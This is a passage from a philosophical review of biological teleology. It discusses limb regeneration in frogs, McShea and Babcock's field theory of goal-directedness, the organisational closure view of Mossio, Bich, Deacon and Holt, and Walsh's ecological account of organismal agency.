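The experiment on legs, by Murugan and colleagues, used adult frogs of the same species, *Xenopus laevis*, which do not normally regrow a lost leg. *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states* describes the procedure for eighteen females. The experimenters amputated each frog's right hind leg through the middle of the thigh bone. An hour later they fitted nine with a small silk-gel device that held five drugs against the stump, including growth hormone, a protein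 that supports nerve cells, and a compound related to vitamin A. They removed the device after 24 hours. The other nine received no device. The original experiment also had a group that wore the device without the drugs, which is needed to separate the effects of the drugs from those of the gel. Levin and Resnik report that a leg regrew over the next year and a half.

They think the contrast between a day's treatment and eighteen months of growth is significant. If a small intervention produces a large and orderly result, the experimenter has probably prompted the cells' own ability to solve problems, and does not need to manage every gene and cell. This is a good reason to look for more such interventions, but it is weaker evidence for goals, because a washing machine also completes a long and orderly process at the press of a button, and would do so even with nothing to wash.

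Levin and Resnik have a stricter test. In reply to the objection that they mistake complexity for intelligence, they say that only experiments that disturb a system can show what it can do. By that standard, the newts and flatworms are better evidence than the frogs, because the newt and flatworm cells dealt with an obstacle. To show that an extra eye was a goal of the cells around it, someone would have to damage the eye while it was forming and see whether the cells repaired it. The legs are also weak evidence about electricity, since the treatment consisted of drugs.

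One could also look for the goal inside the tissue. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes voltage patterns that store rough "setpoints" for organs. One of these, the "electric face", appears in vertebrate embryos and helps determine where the parts of the face will form. When experimenters alter the pattern, the face changes in predictable ways. But to count as a setpoint, the pattern must also guide repairs. A stencil determines the shape of what someone paints through it, but it is not a setpoint, because nothing compares the painting with it and corrects the mistakes. Levin and Resnik believe that voltage patterns do guide repairs in flatworms, whose tissues store a pattern of what to build if an injury occurs later.

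### Is it still just chemistry?

Many biologists will object that cells only follow the laws of chemistry, and that words like "intelligence" only add confusion. Levin and Resnik reply that human brains follow the laws of chemistry too. They expect to find a physical mechanism behind every case of goal-directedness, and they do not believe in minds that exist apart from matter. They compare insisting on molecular descriptions of tissues to using only the equations of electromagnetism to understand a computer, which is possible in principle but would miss the algorithm.

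The reply shows that chemistry and intelligence are compatible, but not that any particular tissue is intelligent. Levin and Resnik agree that only experiments can decide this. They also accept that simple regulation may need no mention of agency, and that natural selection may be enough to explain many adaptations. Electrical or chemical fields can help explain how an embryo takes shape, though they think cells still have to interpret those fields.

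They answer the objection that it is strange to look for cognition where there is no brain by arguing that the brain's mechanisms are much older than brains. Bacteria in biofilms, for example, use ion channels to signal to one another. The age of these channels makes cognition in simple organisms less surprising, but evolution often puts old parts to new uses, so it is not very strong evidence for such cognition, and the behaviour of the newt cells is stronger evidence.

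### Goals that depend on an observer

Levin and Resnik concede that the detection of agency is "fallible, observer-dependent (not objective), and empirical", which seems to undermine the rest of their view. They also say that a system has a goal whenever the tools for studying goals, such as control theory and behavioural science, help us predict and control it well. If this means that goals exist only relative to somebody's tools, their view belongs with those on which purpose is a way of describing organisms. A newt's cells would then lose their goal if a future biologist found a better way to predict and control them.

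A more plausible reading brings them close to the modest realism of Dennett's account of real patterns. On this reading, the observer's skill and equipment would affect only whether a goal is detected, not whether the system has it. Much of what they say fits this reading better, since a setpoint stored in a tissue would be a physical state of the tissue. Successful prediction and control would be evidence that a system has a goal, but having a goal would not consist in that success. Whether such success also shows that the goal explains anything is a further question.

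Even on this reading, the goals arise within the system but need not be good for it, so they are intrinsic in only one of the senses that matter. Levin and Resnik count companies and thermostats as agents, and their definition of a goal does not mention benefit. If the cells in the frogs with extra eyes did have the goal of building an eye, they had it because an experimenter had changed their voltage, and there is no reason to think that an eye in the wrong place did the frog any good. Jonas could fairly say that the frog's cells were carrying out the experimenter's purpose.

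## The view that goal-directedness comes from outside the organism

A homing torpedo can correct its course only while it picks up the sound of its target ship. On the feedback view, the torpedo is goal-directed because of how it responds to that sound. The biologist Daniel McShea and his colleague Gunnar Babcock attribute its goal-directedness mainly to the sound itself, which fills the surrounding water and so can still guide the torpedo back if a current drags it off course. They call such a surrounding structure a field, and in *An externalist teleology* (2021) they argue that everything goal-directed gets its direction from a field outside it. If they are right, bacteria and oaks really are goal-directed, but not because of any inner nature of their own.

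### How a field steers

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs. Between runs it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Molecules from nearby food spread through the water and form a gradient, with the highest concentration at the source. The bacterium's runs last longer when the concentration is rising. It often sets off the wrong way, but those runs are shorter, so on average it gets closer to the food.

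Persistence and plasticity both follow from the size of the gradient. If the water knocks the bacterium off course, the gradient still surrounds it, and its next long run will probably be towards the food. It can also start from anywhere in the gradient. By contrast, once two colliding billiard balls part, neither can correct the other's course.

Cells in an embryo are in a similar position to the bacterium. Early in a fruit fly's development, substances from its cells form gradients across the whole embryo. These differences in concentration guide how the body divides into segments and where the head and limbs form. In sea urchins, the cells that will build the skeleton seem to find their places with the help of a gradient across much of the embryo. A cell that strays is still inside the gradient, and cells that start from different points can each reach the right place.

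Many biologists would say genes guide the embryo's development. Babcock and McShea agree that genes produce the substances in the gradients, but each set of genes sits inside a single cell and contains no map of the embryo. Without gradients, every cell would need instructions in advance on where to go, when to move and what to become, and one mistake could ruin the embryo. They compare this to an economy without prices, in which everyone would need a complete list of what to buy and when.

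According to McShea's research page at Duke University, the direction comes from something large in space, not from anything in the future, so the theory doesn't involve backward causation.

### Real, but not the organism's own

Aristotle thought that an oak has a source of change within itself, whereas a bed gets its form from a carpenter. Babcock and McShea consider this distinction a mistake that has confused people ever since. They argue that living things, like the bed, get their direction from outside, though usually from a field rather than a person. Young sunflowers, for example, turn to follow the sun. The machinery that bends the stem is inside the plant, but it depends on light from outside for its direction, so in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp the plant stops turning from east to west.

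Proponents of this view think goals are more than a manner of speaking. Scientists can detect fields and often measure them, and a field guides what is inside it whether or not anyone describes it that way.

In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) use the theory to reject several either-or choices that they think have distorted the debate. One is whether an organism's direction comes from inside or outside. They reply that we first have to say inside or outside *what*. For example, the gradients in a fruit fly embryo are outside each cell but inside the embryo.

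Another question is whether to explain goal-directedness by mechanisms or by something beyond them. Fields are physical, so the theory needs no vital force, but we cannot find the field by taking apart the goal-directed thing. Unlike a mechanical watch, a watch that receives a signal from a phone corrects itself when it runs slow, and its parts alone do not explain how it gets the right time.

They also deny that only living things are goal-directed. They count a hurricane as goal-directed because it forms within a huge mass of warm, moist, rising air and restores itself after disturbances. They also count a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. On their view, animals differ from these things in degree, depending on how many levels of fields each has inside it and how many goal-directed systems operate side by side. The ball in the bowl has no relevant levels inside it. A dung beetle uses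 the Milky Way to roll its dung ball in a straight line, away from other beetles that might steal it, and it also has many internal systems that control its growth, repair and hormones.

### Lee and McShea's measurements

If goal-directedness comes in degrees, we might be able to measure it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose one measure for persistence and another for plasticity. Persistence is how much more often something moves towards its goal than it would by chance:

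P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the total number of moves, G is the number towards the goal, and R is the proportion that would be towards the goal if the thing moved at random. Something that always moves towards its goal scores 1, and something that moves at random scores about 0.

To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and fit a straight line. If the line has slope S, plasticity is 1/S. An animal that always went straight to its goal would score 1. An animal whose path grew by two centimetres for each extra centimetre of distance would score 0.5.

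They first applied the measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel with a steady gradient of an attractive chemical. Every half second, they checked whether each bacterium had moved towards the higher concentration. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.27 per cent) were in that direction. Chance would give 50 per cent, so persistence was (0.5227 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.045. Most of the channel gave similar values, which shows how weakly a field can guide movement. For plasticity, they drew two finishing lines across the channel and got 0.71 for one and 0.50 for the other. They could include only bacteria that reached a line during the recording, so some with long paths may be missing.

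They then asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger and moving along a grid. Over 40 trials, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, excluding the greatest distances, where there were few moves. Plasticity was only 0.18.

Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly separate abilities, because the bacteria did better on one and the person on the other. They do not conclude that bacteria are more plastic than people, because the tasks were so different. That difference also weakens their first conclusion.

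People who reject field theory can use the measures equally well, so the results do not test the theory. We also cannot use the measures to determine which things have goals, as Lee and McShea acknowledge. A stone falling straight down would score 1 on both, much better than the bacteria. Someone also has to decide what the goal is before calculating anything, which is not straightforward even for *E. coli*, because the bacteria could not digest the chemical in the channel. The measures show how well the bacteria climbed the gradient, but not whether their goal was the chemical or food.

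### Does the theory include too much?

McShea and Babcock accept that their theory makes a ball in a bowl goal-directed, though most people will think this shows the theory has gone wrong. They think that people who limit goals to living things have to explain why goals should have appeared exactly when life began.

This is a reasonable challenge, but a theory that treats everything as a matter of degree needs a good way to rank things, and counting levels of fields may not be one. Almost anything that surrounds something else can be a field. One of Babcock and McShea's own examples is the wall of a balloon, which keeps in the gas. So a balloon rolling in a bowl seems to have one more level than a marble doing the same, yet it is no closer to having a purpose. They could say that the wall only blocks the gas and doesn't direct it, but then they would have to explain what directing is. According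 to *purpose agency and field theory*, the John Templeton Foundation's description of a grant for this research, the theory still needs more work on what counts as a directing field.

### Where to go and what to look for

The same lamp attracts moths and repels cockroaches, so its light alone cannot explain why they respond differently.

Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene has switched. They answer that this involves two goal-directed systems. In one, light guides the organism's movements at both stages. In the other, something larger than the gene, such as a chemical gradient in the organism's body, probably controls the switch, if the switch is also persistent and plastic.

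This may explain what operates the switch, but it implies that the light does not determine the goal. A compass can show a walker where north is, but not whether she should go there. Similarly, the light gives the organism a direction, and the organism's own state determines whether it moves that way or the opposite way. Babcock and McShea allow something like this for embryos too, since they say that genes mainly determine whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat.

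They mostly use "guidance" to mean information about where the goal is, and they make a good case that this information usually comes from something larger than whatever is moving. But someone who asks whether a bacterium has a purpose of its own is asking what makes food its goal, not how it finds the food.

### Wants as fields

A person's wants seem to come from within. In Lee and McShea's experiment, the person could feel the heat only from about ten centimetres away on average. Before he got that close, he was already looking for it with no heat to guide him, and he still did better than chance, probably because he avoided the edges and tried new places.

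McShea and Babcock would answer that a desire is itself a field. They follow the philosopher David Hume, who held that reasoning cannot make us act without a desire. Suppose a woman is walking to the post office to send a letter. A neighbour stops her for a chat, and then a dog chases her off the pavement. Her desire to send the letter persists and brings her back to her route. McShea and Babcock suggest that this desire is a pattern of activity in her brain that physically surrounds the smaller systems for thinking and moving, as the gradient surrounds the bacterium, so it would be outside those systems while still being inside her.

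They call this speculative and admit that it lacks positive support. It could easily be wrong about the brain. In one common model of voluntary action, a chain of causes runs from the front of the brain to areas that control movement, and neither surrounds the other.

Even if the proposal is correct, it makes wants external only to parts of a person. Babcock and McShea appeal to larger fields to show that wants ultimately come from outside the person. The smell of a bakery can make people want bread, and past natural selection may have given infants a fear of spiders. They make the same argument about the gradients in an embryo, which natural selection has shaped. But a food gradient corrects a bacterium's course while it swims. The conditions in which its ancestors lived don't correct its behavior now and only help explain why it responds as it does.

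So the theory shows at most that an organism's goals depend on things outside it, which counts against intrinsic purpose only if "intrinsic" means independent of everything else. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) distinguish goal-directedness, which comes from external fields, from self-directedness. They hold that a thing's degree of agency depends on how many fields it contains and how deeply these are nested.

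### Falling stones and warm bodies

García-Valdecasas challenges field theory in *Living systems are targeted* (2025), drawing on a distinction from his earlier paper with Terrence Deacon. They call a process terminal if it runs by itself until it reaches a limit that outside conditions set. A dropped stone, for example, falls until something stops it, which happens sooner if there is a table in the way and later if there is a pit. Frozen food left in a kitchen likewise warms to room temperature.

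A target-directed process reaches or holds a value that something within the system sets, and doing so takes work. For example, a corpse in a room at 15 degrees cools to 15 degrees, but a living person there keeps a body temperature of about 37 degrees by burning food and, if necessary, shivering. In a desert at 45 degrees, she stays at about 37 by sweating, so her surroundings alone can't explain her temperature.

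By this standard, the ball in the bowl is like the stone, because the shape of the bowl determines where it stops. Deacon and García-Valdecasas add that terminal processes have no conditions of satisfaction, so they can neither succeed nor fail. A stone that lodges in a tree has not failed at anything, but a person whose body temperature drops to 30 degrees Celsius is in serious danger.

They agree with field theorists that all causal tendencies depend on outside influences, and that saying an organism's parts have purposes explains nothing. But they think the parts can together produce conditions that act on each part from outside yet belong to the whole organism. McShea and Babcock could accept much of this, since they say the fields behind daily bodily rhythms lie mostly inside the organism. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call such fields intrinsic. Still, the difference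 between terminal and target-directed processes is a better reason to deny that stones have goals than the number of levels inside stones is.

The distinction is harder to apply to the bacterium in its gradient. It ends up wherever the chemical is most concentrated, so outside conditions determine where it stops, as they do for the stone. But it has to work to get there, and the food it finds normally helps keep it alive. Deacon and García-Valdecasas would presumably treat its swimming as they treat eating, which counters the body's constant loss of energy.

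Thermostats are a more serious difficulty, because they also use energy to hold a value that an internal setting determines. One difference is that somebody chose the thermostat's setting, whereas nobody chose 37 degrees for the human body. Deacon and García-Valdecasas also say that the work in a teleological process must ultimately benefit someone or something, and a thermostat that works well benefits the people in the room.

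## The view that self-maintaining organisation has a purpose of its own

Hans Jonas thought that living things differ from artefacts mainly in that their existence depends on their own activity. A knife can lie in a drawer for a century and still be a knife, and keeping itself in existence is no part of its purpose. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas based his account of purpose on metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism takes in matter, turns some of it into its own substance and gets rid of the rest. A mouse survives only as long as it keeps replacing its matter in this way, so, unlike a knife, it has something at stake in what it does.

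In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this continual rebuilding autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, along with a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own components.

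Maturana and Varela at first described living things as machines and thought that purposes belonged only to an observer's description of them. Varela later changed his mind. In 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that self-producing organisms are natural purposes in Kant's sense, meaning that they are causes and effects of themselves. Gambarotto and Nahas want biologists to take this side of Kant more seriously.

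### How parts keep one another going

A theory based on this idea has to explain what it means for parts to produce one another. The usual answer starts from how energy does work. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's example of a cannon. Gunpowder that explodes in the open scatters its energy in all directions, but a cannon's barrel channels the energy so that it launches a ball. The barrel is a constraint, and people have to do work to make it and to keep it from rusting away. An organism's constraints also channel energy, but the organism uses some of that energy to rebuild the constraints themselves.

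In 2015 Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio made this precise with a few definitions:

- A process is a physical or chemical change that produces, maintains or destroys something.
- A constraint influences a process but does not itself change over the period in question.
- One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or maintains the first.
- A set of constraints has closure if each of them depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it.

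The period matters because the same thing can be a constraint over a short time and the product of a process over a longer one. An artery directs the blood during a single heartbeat and is much the same afterwards, but its wall lasts for years only because the body keeps repairing it. Cuciniello gives the similar example of an amoeba's outer membrane, which controls what enters and leaves the cell while the cell's molecules continually rebuild it.

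The heart, the blood vessels and the cells of the lungs form a small part of such a set:

| Part | What it does to the blood | How this helps the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Pushes it round the body | Vessel walls and lung tissue receive food and oxygen |
| Blood vessels | Direct where it goes | Blood reaches the heart muscle and the lungs |
| Lung cells | Let oxygen into it | Heart and vessel cells can release energy from food |

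On this view, a part's function is its contribution to maintaining an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart is for pumping blood because pumping helps keep the whole body alive, including the heart. If the heart stops, the cells of the vessels and lungs die, and so do its own. The heart's sound has no function because no other part depends on the sound.

The organisation is closed only in the sense that its parts depend on one another. It still needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, explains how we can also use closure to determine where an organism ends. A plant depends on the sun, but the sun does not depend on the plant, so the sun is not part of it.

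Closure requires more than a circle of causes. Rain fills the rivers, the rivers run into the sea, and seawater evaporates and falls again as rain. But the mountains and the sea floor that shape this flow would be there without it. In an organism, the structures that channel the flow of matter and energy exist only because of what that flow does.

### Why a flame falls short

A candle flame is a harder case because it helps to maintain the conditions it needs, and so also seems to have something at stake. Its heat melts the wax and turns it into a vapour that burns, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. If a draught disturbs the flame, it wavers and recovers.

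Defenders of the organisational view answer that a flame has no parts that do different jobs. As Holt points out, mutual dependence requires at least two different things, and a flame is a single pattern of burning gas. The wick channels the wax, but the flame consumes the wick and does not build it. According to Nahas and Sachs, Deacon excludes flames and whirlpools for a related reason. He holds that their surroundings produce them, and that they have no unified structure of their own that does the work of maintaining them.

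Deacon and García-Valdecasas add that processes of this kind undermine themselves. They become orderly because order lets them use up their source of energy faster. A flame cannot slow its use of wax when the candle burns low, but *Escherichia coli* can turn on the genes for digesting lactose when its glucose runs out.

These differences are real, but they may not be differences in purpose. We need distinct parts to say what each part is for, but a thing without them might still have a goal as a whole. If self-maintenance were enough for a goal, the flame would seem to have a very simple one. The contrast with the bacterium is more convincing, because the bacterium changes what it does when its survival is at risk. But then purpose requires regulation as well as self-maintenance.

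### From self-maintenance to purpose

Mossio and Leonardo Bich gave the main argument for this view in 2017, in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?* It goes roughly as follows:

1. The parts of an organism exist only under conditions that other parts help to produce.
2. The activity of the whole organisation therefore helps to produce the conditions for its own existence.
3. This means that the effects of the activity help to explain why the activity is still going on. The heart beats partly because the blood it has circulated keeps it alive. This involves no backward causation.
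4. The conditions that the organisation produces for itself are its goal. For living things, Mossio and Bich write, their "goal and their own existence are one and the same thing".
5. The organisation will cease to exist unless its parts act in certain ways. These ways of acting are norms, and a part that does not act in them is failing.

If the argument works, it finds in the body itself a standard for calling something a mistake, which Descartes thought we could never do. When a sugar that *E. coli* cannot digest sets off its switch, Mossio and Bich can call this a mistake without comparing the bacterium with others, because they judge what the switch did by what this bacterium needs to stay alive.

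This norm differs from the one that comes from natural selection. Cuciniello discusses a goat that is born with two legs but manages to live. It is defective by the standard of natural selection, which favoured goats with four legs. But if the standard is whether its parts keep it alive, it does as well as any other living goat. This suits people who think health depends on an animal's present condition. However, a vet would probably say something is wrong with the goat even if it is in no danger, and it is hard to see how staying alive could be the norm it fails to meet.

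The weakest point in the argument is the move from the third step to the fourth. An organism's activity keeps it in existence, but it does not obviously follow that existence is its goal. Holt argues that Peter McLaughlin's earlier account of this kind relies on a value judgement that persistence is the only good and the only goal of living things. If Holt is right, McLaughlin added that value himself and did not find it in nature.

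One reply is that a norm doesn't require anyone to value the outcome, or the world to be better for having a particular mouse in it. When a mouse starves, the thing that was maintaining itself no longer exists, whether or not anybody minds. This seems enough to show that starving is bad for the mouse in a way that running slow is not bad for a clock. It does not establish the much stronger claim that staying alive is the mouse's only goal.

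Other critics object to the idea that an organism controls itself as a whole. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued in 2025 that some particular part is always in control. When an animal escapes from a predator, for example, neurons control the movement. Cuciniello answers that the organisational view does not need a whole that acts on its parts from above. Saying that the heart depends on the whole body just means that it depends on the network of other parts. Cuciniello thinks this also answers Teufel's argument against self-causing wholes, because the relations between the parts can stay the same while their matter changes.

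### Deacon's autogen

Even the simplest bacterium has too many interlocking processes for anyone to tell which of them it would need in order to have a purpose. Deacon therefore devised a much simpler system, the autogen, which combines two kinds of chemical process. It would work like this:

1. Molecule A speeds up the formation of molecule B from raw materials in the surroundings, and B speeds up the formation of A. The more there is of each, the faster both of them form.
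2. The reactions also produce a by-product, whose molecules fit together into a shell like that of a virus.
3. There is most of the by-product where the reactions are fastest, so shells tend to form there and to enclose some A and B.
4. Once a shell has closed, no more raw materials can get in. The reactions stop, and the autogen is inert.
5. If the shell breaks open where there are raw materials, the reactions start again and produce more of the by-product, and a new shell forms. If the contents have scattered, there may be more than one.

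Each process would run down by itself. The reactions would use up the raw materials nearby, or A and B would drift apart. The shell would stop growing once too little of the by-product was left around it. When the processes occur together, each keeps the other from running down too soon. The reactions replace the by-product that the growing shell uses up, and the shell holds A and B together and stops the reactions while raw materials remain outside. The two terminal processes therefore make up a single target-directed process.

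Unlike a flame, an autogen could stop before using up its supplies and start again later. It also would not need a living cell to copy it, as an ordinary virus does.

The two ingredients are well established. Molecules that help form one another are common in living things, and the shells of viruses assemble themselves. The combination is still hypothetical. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call it "potentially realizable" and say it makes their theory testable, but do not report that anyone has built one. They also claim that a purpose requires at least two linked processes of this kind. Their model describes only one way in which a purpose might arise, so it cannot establish that claim.

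If a chemist built an autogen, it would show that something can repair and copy itself without any past natural selection. That would be important, because Darwin's theory assumes that things already reproduce. But it would not show that forming a shell was the autogen's goal. Deacon and García-Valdecasas think forming the shell would be its goal, because the result has "intrinsic value" for the system that produces it. A critic could accept the chemistry and still ask why persisting should have value for a few molecules in a shell.

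The autogen also fits Jonas's account badly, since it does nothing once its shell has closed. Some dry seeds raise the same difficulty, since they can survive for years with almost no metabolism. Jonas could say that the seeds are waiting to resume the activity that makes them alive. The closed shell matters to Deacon and García-Valdecasas because it preserves the system's ability to rebuild itself.

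### Salmon and suicidal cells

A Pacific salmon stops feeding on its way back to the stream where it hatched, spawns there and soon dies. If the goal of every organism is its own existence, the salmon's journey works against that goal. More generally, reproductive organs do little to keep their owner alive. A castrated horse can live a long life. If a part's function is to help maintain the organisation that maintains it, testicles seem to have no function.

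Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno answered in 2011 that parents and offspring belong to a larger organisation that lasts for many generations. Holt explains that on this proposal the semen of a grandfather, a father and a son counts as stages of a single trait, much as a person has the same heart at ten and at thirty. The trait helps to maintain the family line, which in turn maintains the trait. The proposal can account for reproduction, but only by treating the family line as the thing that maintains itself, so the salmon would be swimming upstream for the sake of its line.

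Craig Delancey suggested in 2006 that there are two kinds of function. Some parts help to keep themselves in existence, and others help to produce more parts of the same kind. This describes reproduction more naturally. But a testicle that helps to produce a son's testicles has not produced itself, so no causal circle remains to explain why the part has a purpose.

Holt thinks the same problem arises inside the body, because many cells kill themselves. When a cell dies of injury or poison, it swells and leaks its contents, which causes inflammation. In apoptosis, a more orderly kind of death, the cell shrinks and breaks into small fragments, which other cells consume without inflammation. A central enzyme in this process, caspase-3, cuts a protein that normally inhibits a second enzyme, and the second enzyme then breaks up the cell's DNA. DNA damage can trigger apoptosis through the gene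 *p53*, and mutations in that gene are strongly associated with tumours.

Biologists say that caspase-3 has a function and that something has gone wrong when cells fail to die. But caspase-3 performs this function by helping to destroy the cell that contains it. Holt concludes that the organisational view cannot account for this function without a change like Delancey's.

This may be too strict a requirement for a molecule. The death of a damaged cell can help keep the body alive, and the body goes on making caspase-3 in other cells. It seems enough that the body maintains itself, even if some of its parts are destroyed in helping it do so. The cell is a bigger difficulty, because many defenders of the organisational view hold that cells are self-maintaining systems too. If they are right, apoptosis serves the body's purpose but defeats the cell's. A honeybee that dies when it stings has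 much the same relation to its colony.

### Does the view depend on history after all?

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that reproduction causes even more trouble for the organisational view. They think any plausible way of giving functions to reproductive organs must appeal to what those organs did in earlier generations. The selected-effects theory already does that, so the organisational view would just be another version of it.

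Mossio and Saborido replied that closure is a pattern of dependence between parts, which we can describe without saying what came first. The heart and lungs depend on each other whether or not hearts ever competed with anything else.

The two theories differ at least about the heart of Swampman, the accidental copy of Donald Davidson. It is for pumping on the organisational view, because it and the rest of his body keep each other alive, but not on the selected-effects theory. Defenders of the organisational view disagree about when the heart acquires this function. According to Holt, McLaughlin requires that the heart's effects have already helped to maintain it, so Swampman's first few beats would have no function. Others base the function on effects the heart will have, or do not refer to time at all. But even McLaughlin requires only a short past, not ancestors or selection.

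Artiga and Martínez have a better case about reproductive organs. Swampman's reproductive organs belong to no family line that similar organs have helped to maintain. Either they get a function from their ability to start a new line, or they have none, in which case the function of such organs depends on ancestry, much as the selected-effects theory says.

### What a tadpole is for

As a tadpole grows, its body breaks down its gills and tail and builds lungs and legs. Most people would say it is becoming a frog, but if its goal is to maintain its present organisation, these changes look like failure.

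Cuciniello argues that there are two versions of the organisational view, which deal with such changes differently. In the minimal version, the relations between an organism's parts stay the same, and any changes serve to preserve them. After someone loses a kidney, for example, the remaining one grows larger and does the work of both. Cuciniello thinks this version succeeds in making purpose part of science, since it requires only ordinary physical causes that happen to form a circle. But it succeeds because it is a theory of physiology, of how an existing body keeps itself going. It explains little about how the body came to be like that.

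The regulative version gives a larger role to parts that control other parts. The controlling parts respond to changes inside or outside the organism by speeding up some activities, slowing others down or switching to a different set. Bich and Derek Skillings used this idea in 2024 to explain development. They argue that an animal's goal at each stage is to maintain its current organisation, not to reach a later stage, and that its own regulation produces the change from one stage to the next. A tadpole and the frog it becomes are the same animal because a continuous causal process links them, even though hardly any particular part or activity has to survive.

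Laura Nuño de la Rosa had already raised a difficulty for this in 2010. A fertilised egg is a single well-integrated cell, but soon after it divides, a vertebrate embryo is not integrated as a whole and can still split into twins for some time. At this stage there seems to be no single organism that maintains itself. Bich and Skillings reply that development starts when the cells have come together to form one organism, not with the egg. Their reply is consistent, but it excludes some of the most dramatic changes in an animal's early life from its development.

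Tiago Rama objects that an organism's present needs cannot explain what it develops into. A tadpole's need for oxygen explains why it has working gills, but not why it exchanges them for lungs or why the later stages lead to a frog. Bich and Skillings can point to the regulation that directs the change, but Cuciniello asks where the goals of that regulation come from. If natural selection shaped the regulation, the tadpole seems to be carrying out a plan it did nothing to set, and the organisational view again depends on the theory it was supposed to replace.

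Cuciniello's tentative solution is that the system that determines its own goals might be the whole line of organisms over many generations, since organisms influence their own evolution. Cuciniello admits that this still needs a proper defence.

The worry about selection may be less serious than it looks. A tadpole inherits its way of changing, as it inherits its gills, but the lungs it grows will still keep this particular animal alive. The purpose could therefore benefit the tadpole even if the tadpole did not choose it. Rama's objection is harder to answer. Aristotle's best example of a natural end was growth into a mature form, such as an acorn becoming an oak. The minimal version can explain what the grown oak's leaves and roots are for, but not why an acorn is supposed to become anything.

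### Purposes that serve another organism

Defenders of the organisational view often say that the purposes of living things are always intrinsic and those of artefacts always extrinsic. Holt argues that this is too simple, because organisms often serve one another. On her analysis, a purpose is intrinsic to a system only if the means and the end both lie within the system, the system has some control over how the means lead to the end, and the result helps to maintain the system.

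Many bacteria in dental plaque seem not to meet these conditions. Plaque is a biofilm, a community of bacteria living together on a surface. *Streptococcus gordonii* attaches itself to a tooth and turns on genes that help recruit another species, *Porphyromonas gingivalis*. In many biofilms, bacteria also release signalling molecules and adjust their behaviour to the amount around them. Making these molecules can use a lot of a bacterium's resources, and much of the benefit goes to its neighbours.

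Bich and Daniel Nicholson reply that the biofilm as a whole may be a self-maintaining system. The bacteria would then be working for something they belong to, as a heart does. Holt accepts that this may be true of some biofilms, though biologists do not yet know enough to be sure. But she points out that the purpose would still be intrinsic to the biofilm rather than to the bacterium.

Such arrangements are also very common. The mealybug *Planococcus* has bacteria living inside it, and those bacteria have other bacteria living inside them. To make the amino acid phenylalanine, the outer bacterium carries out the first stage, the inner one carries out the next, the outer one takes over again, and the insect completes the process. All three help keep the insect alive, and each counts as a self-maintaining system in its own right.

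Parasites are different because they do not form a larger whole with their hosts. When a certain barnacle infects a male crab, his abdomen widens and he cares for the barnacle's eggs as a female crab would care for her own. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* makes an infected ant leave its colony and clamp its jaws on a leaf about 25 centimetres above the forest floor. The fungus then kills the ant and spreads its spores from there, so the bite is useful only to the fungus.

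One could say that the bite belongs to the fungus, since the fungus controls it and benefits from it. Holt notes that this might work for the act of biting, but not for the jaws, which are part of the ant and gain nothing from what they do. The same reasoning would make a dam part of the beaver that built it, because beavers control their dams and depend on them. The pond behind the dam and the plants the beaver eats there might count as parts too. Closure was supposed to determine where an organism ends, but on this reasoning it no longer does so clearly.

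Holt's examples show that some biological purposes are not intrinsic, but they leave open that others are. She argues that an organism can serve another's ends in this way only if it already has ends of its own. The fungus diverts an ant from feeding itself and working for its colony, whereas a knife was not doing anything for itself before someone picked it up.

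## The view that an organism's ends come from its way of life or its nature

A healthy ant spends its life foraging, tending larvae and defending the nest, and much of this does nothing to keep the ant alive. People whistle, which doesn't affect their survival, and smoke, which shortens their lives. Anyone who thinks survival is an organism's only goal has to treat such behaviour as an indirect way of staying alive or as an exception. The philosopher Denis Walsh avoids this problem by starting from what organisms visibly do in their surroundings.

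### Goals in plain view

Walsh calls his account of agency ecological, and Nahas sets it out in terms of goals, repertoires and affordances. A goal is a state of affairs that an organism can reliably bring about in varied circumstances. Its repertoire is the range of things it can do. An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an opportunity or danger in an organism's surroundings, given its goals and repertoire. A hole in a skirting board affords escape to a mouse but not to the cat chasing it. An organism is an agent if it can use its repertoire to respond to affordances in ways that help it reach its goals.

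A mouse will run to a piece of cheese at the bottom of a bowl, and a ball will roll to the same place. But Nahas points out that the mouse could have done something else. If a noise frightens it halfway, it may give up the cheese and jump out of the bowl, while the ball can only roll to the bottom. A homing torpedo corrects its course, but it has only one goal, whereas an animal has many and reorders their priority as its situation changes.

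Walsh does not try to derive goals from physics or chemistry first. Fermín Fulda, who defends the same account, compares goals to a liquid's viscosity, its resistance to flow. Molecules are responsible for viscosity, but an engineer can measure it and predict how oil will move through a pipe without mentioning them. Similarly, a naturalist can see that a rabbit is fleeing and a cat is stalking it, and can predict what each will do next, without knowing how their bodies make this possible. Walsh also holds that the goals explain what the animals do, which is a separate claim.

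Nahas concedes that the account assumes what the organisational view tries to explain, and recalls Bertrand Russell's remark about the benefits of theft over honest toil, but argues that if biologists cannot make sense of behaviour without goals, they are as entitled to goals as physicists are to viscosity. But physicists went on to explain viscosity, as James Clerk Maxwell did for gases in 1860 by deriving it from the motion of their molecules. So the comparison justifies studying goals before anyone has explained them, but it does not show that they need no explanation.

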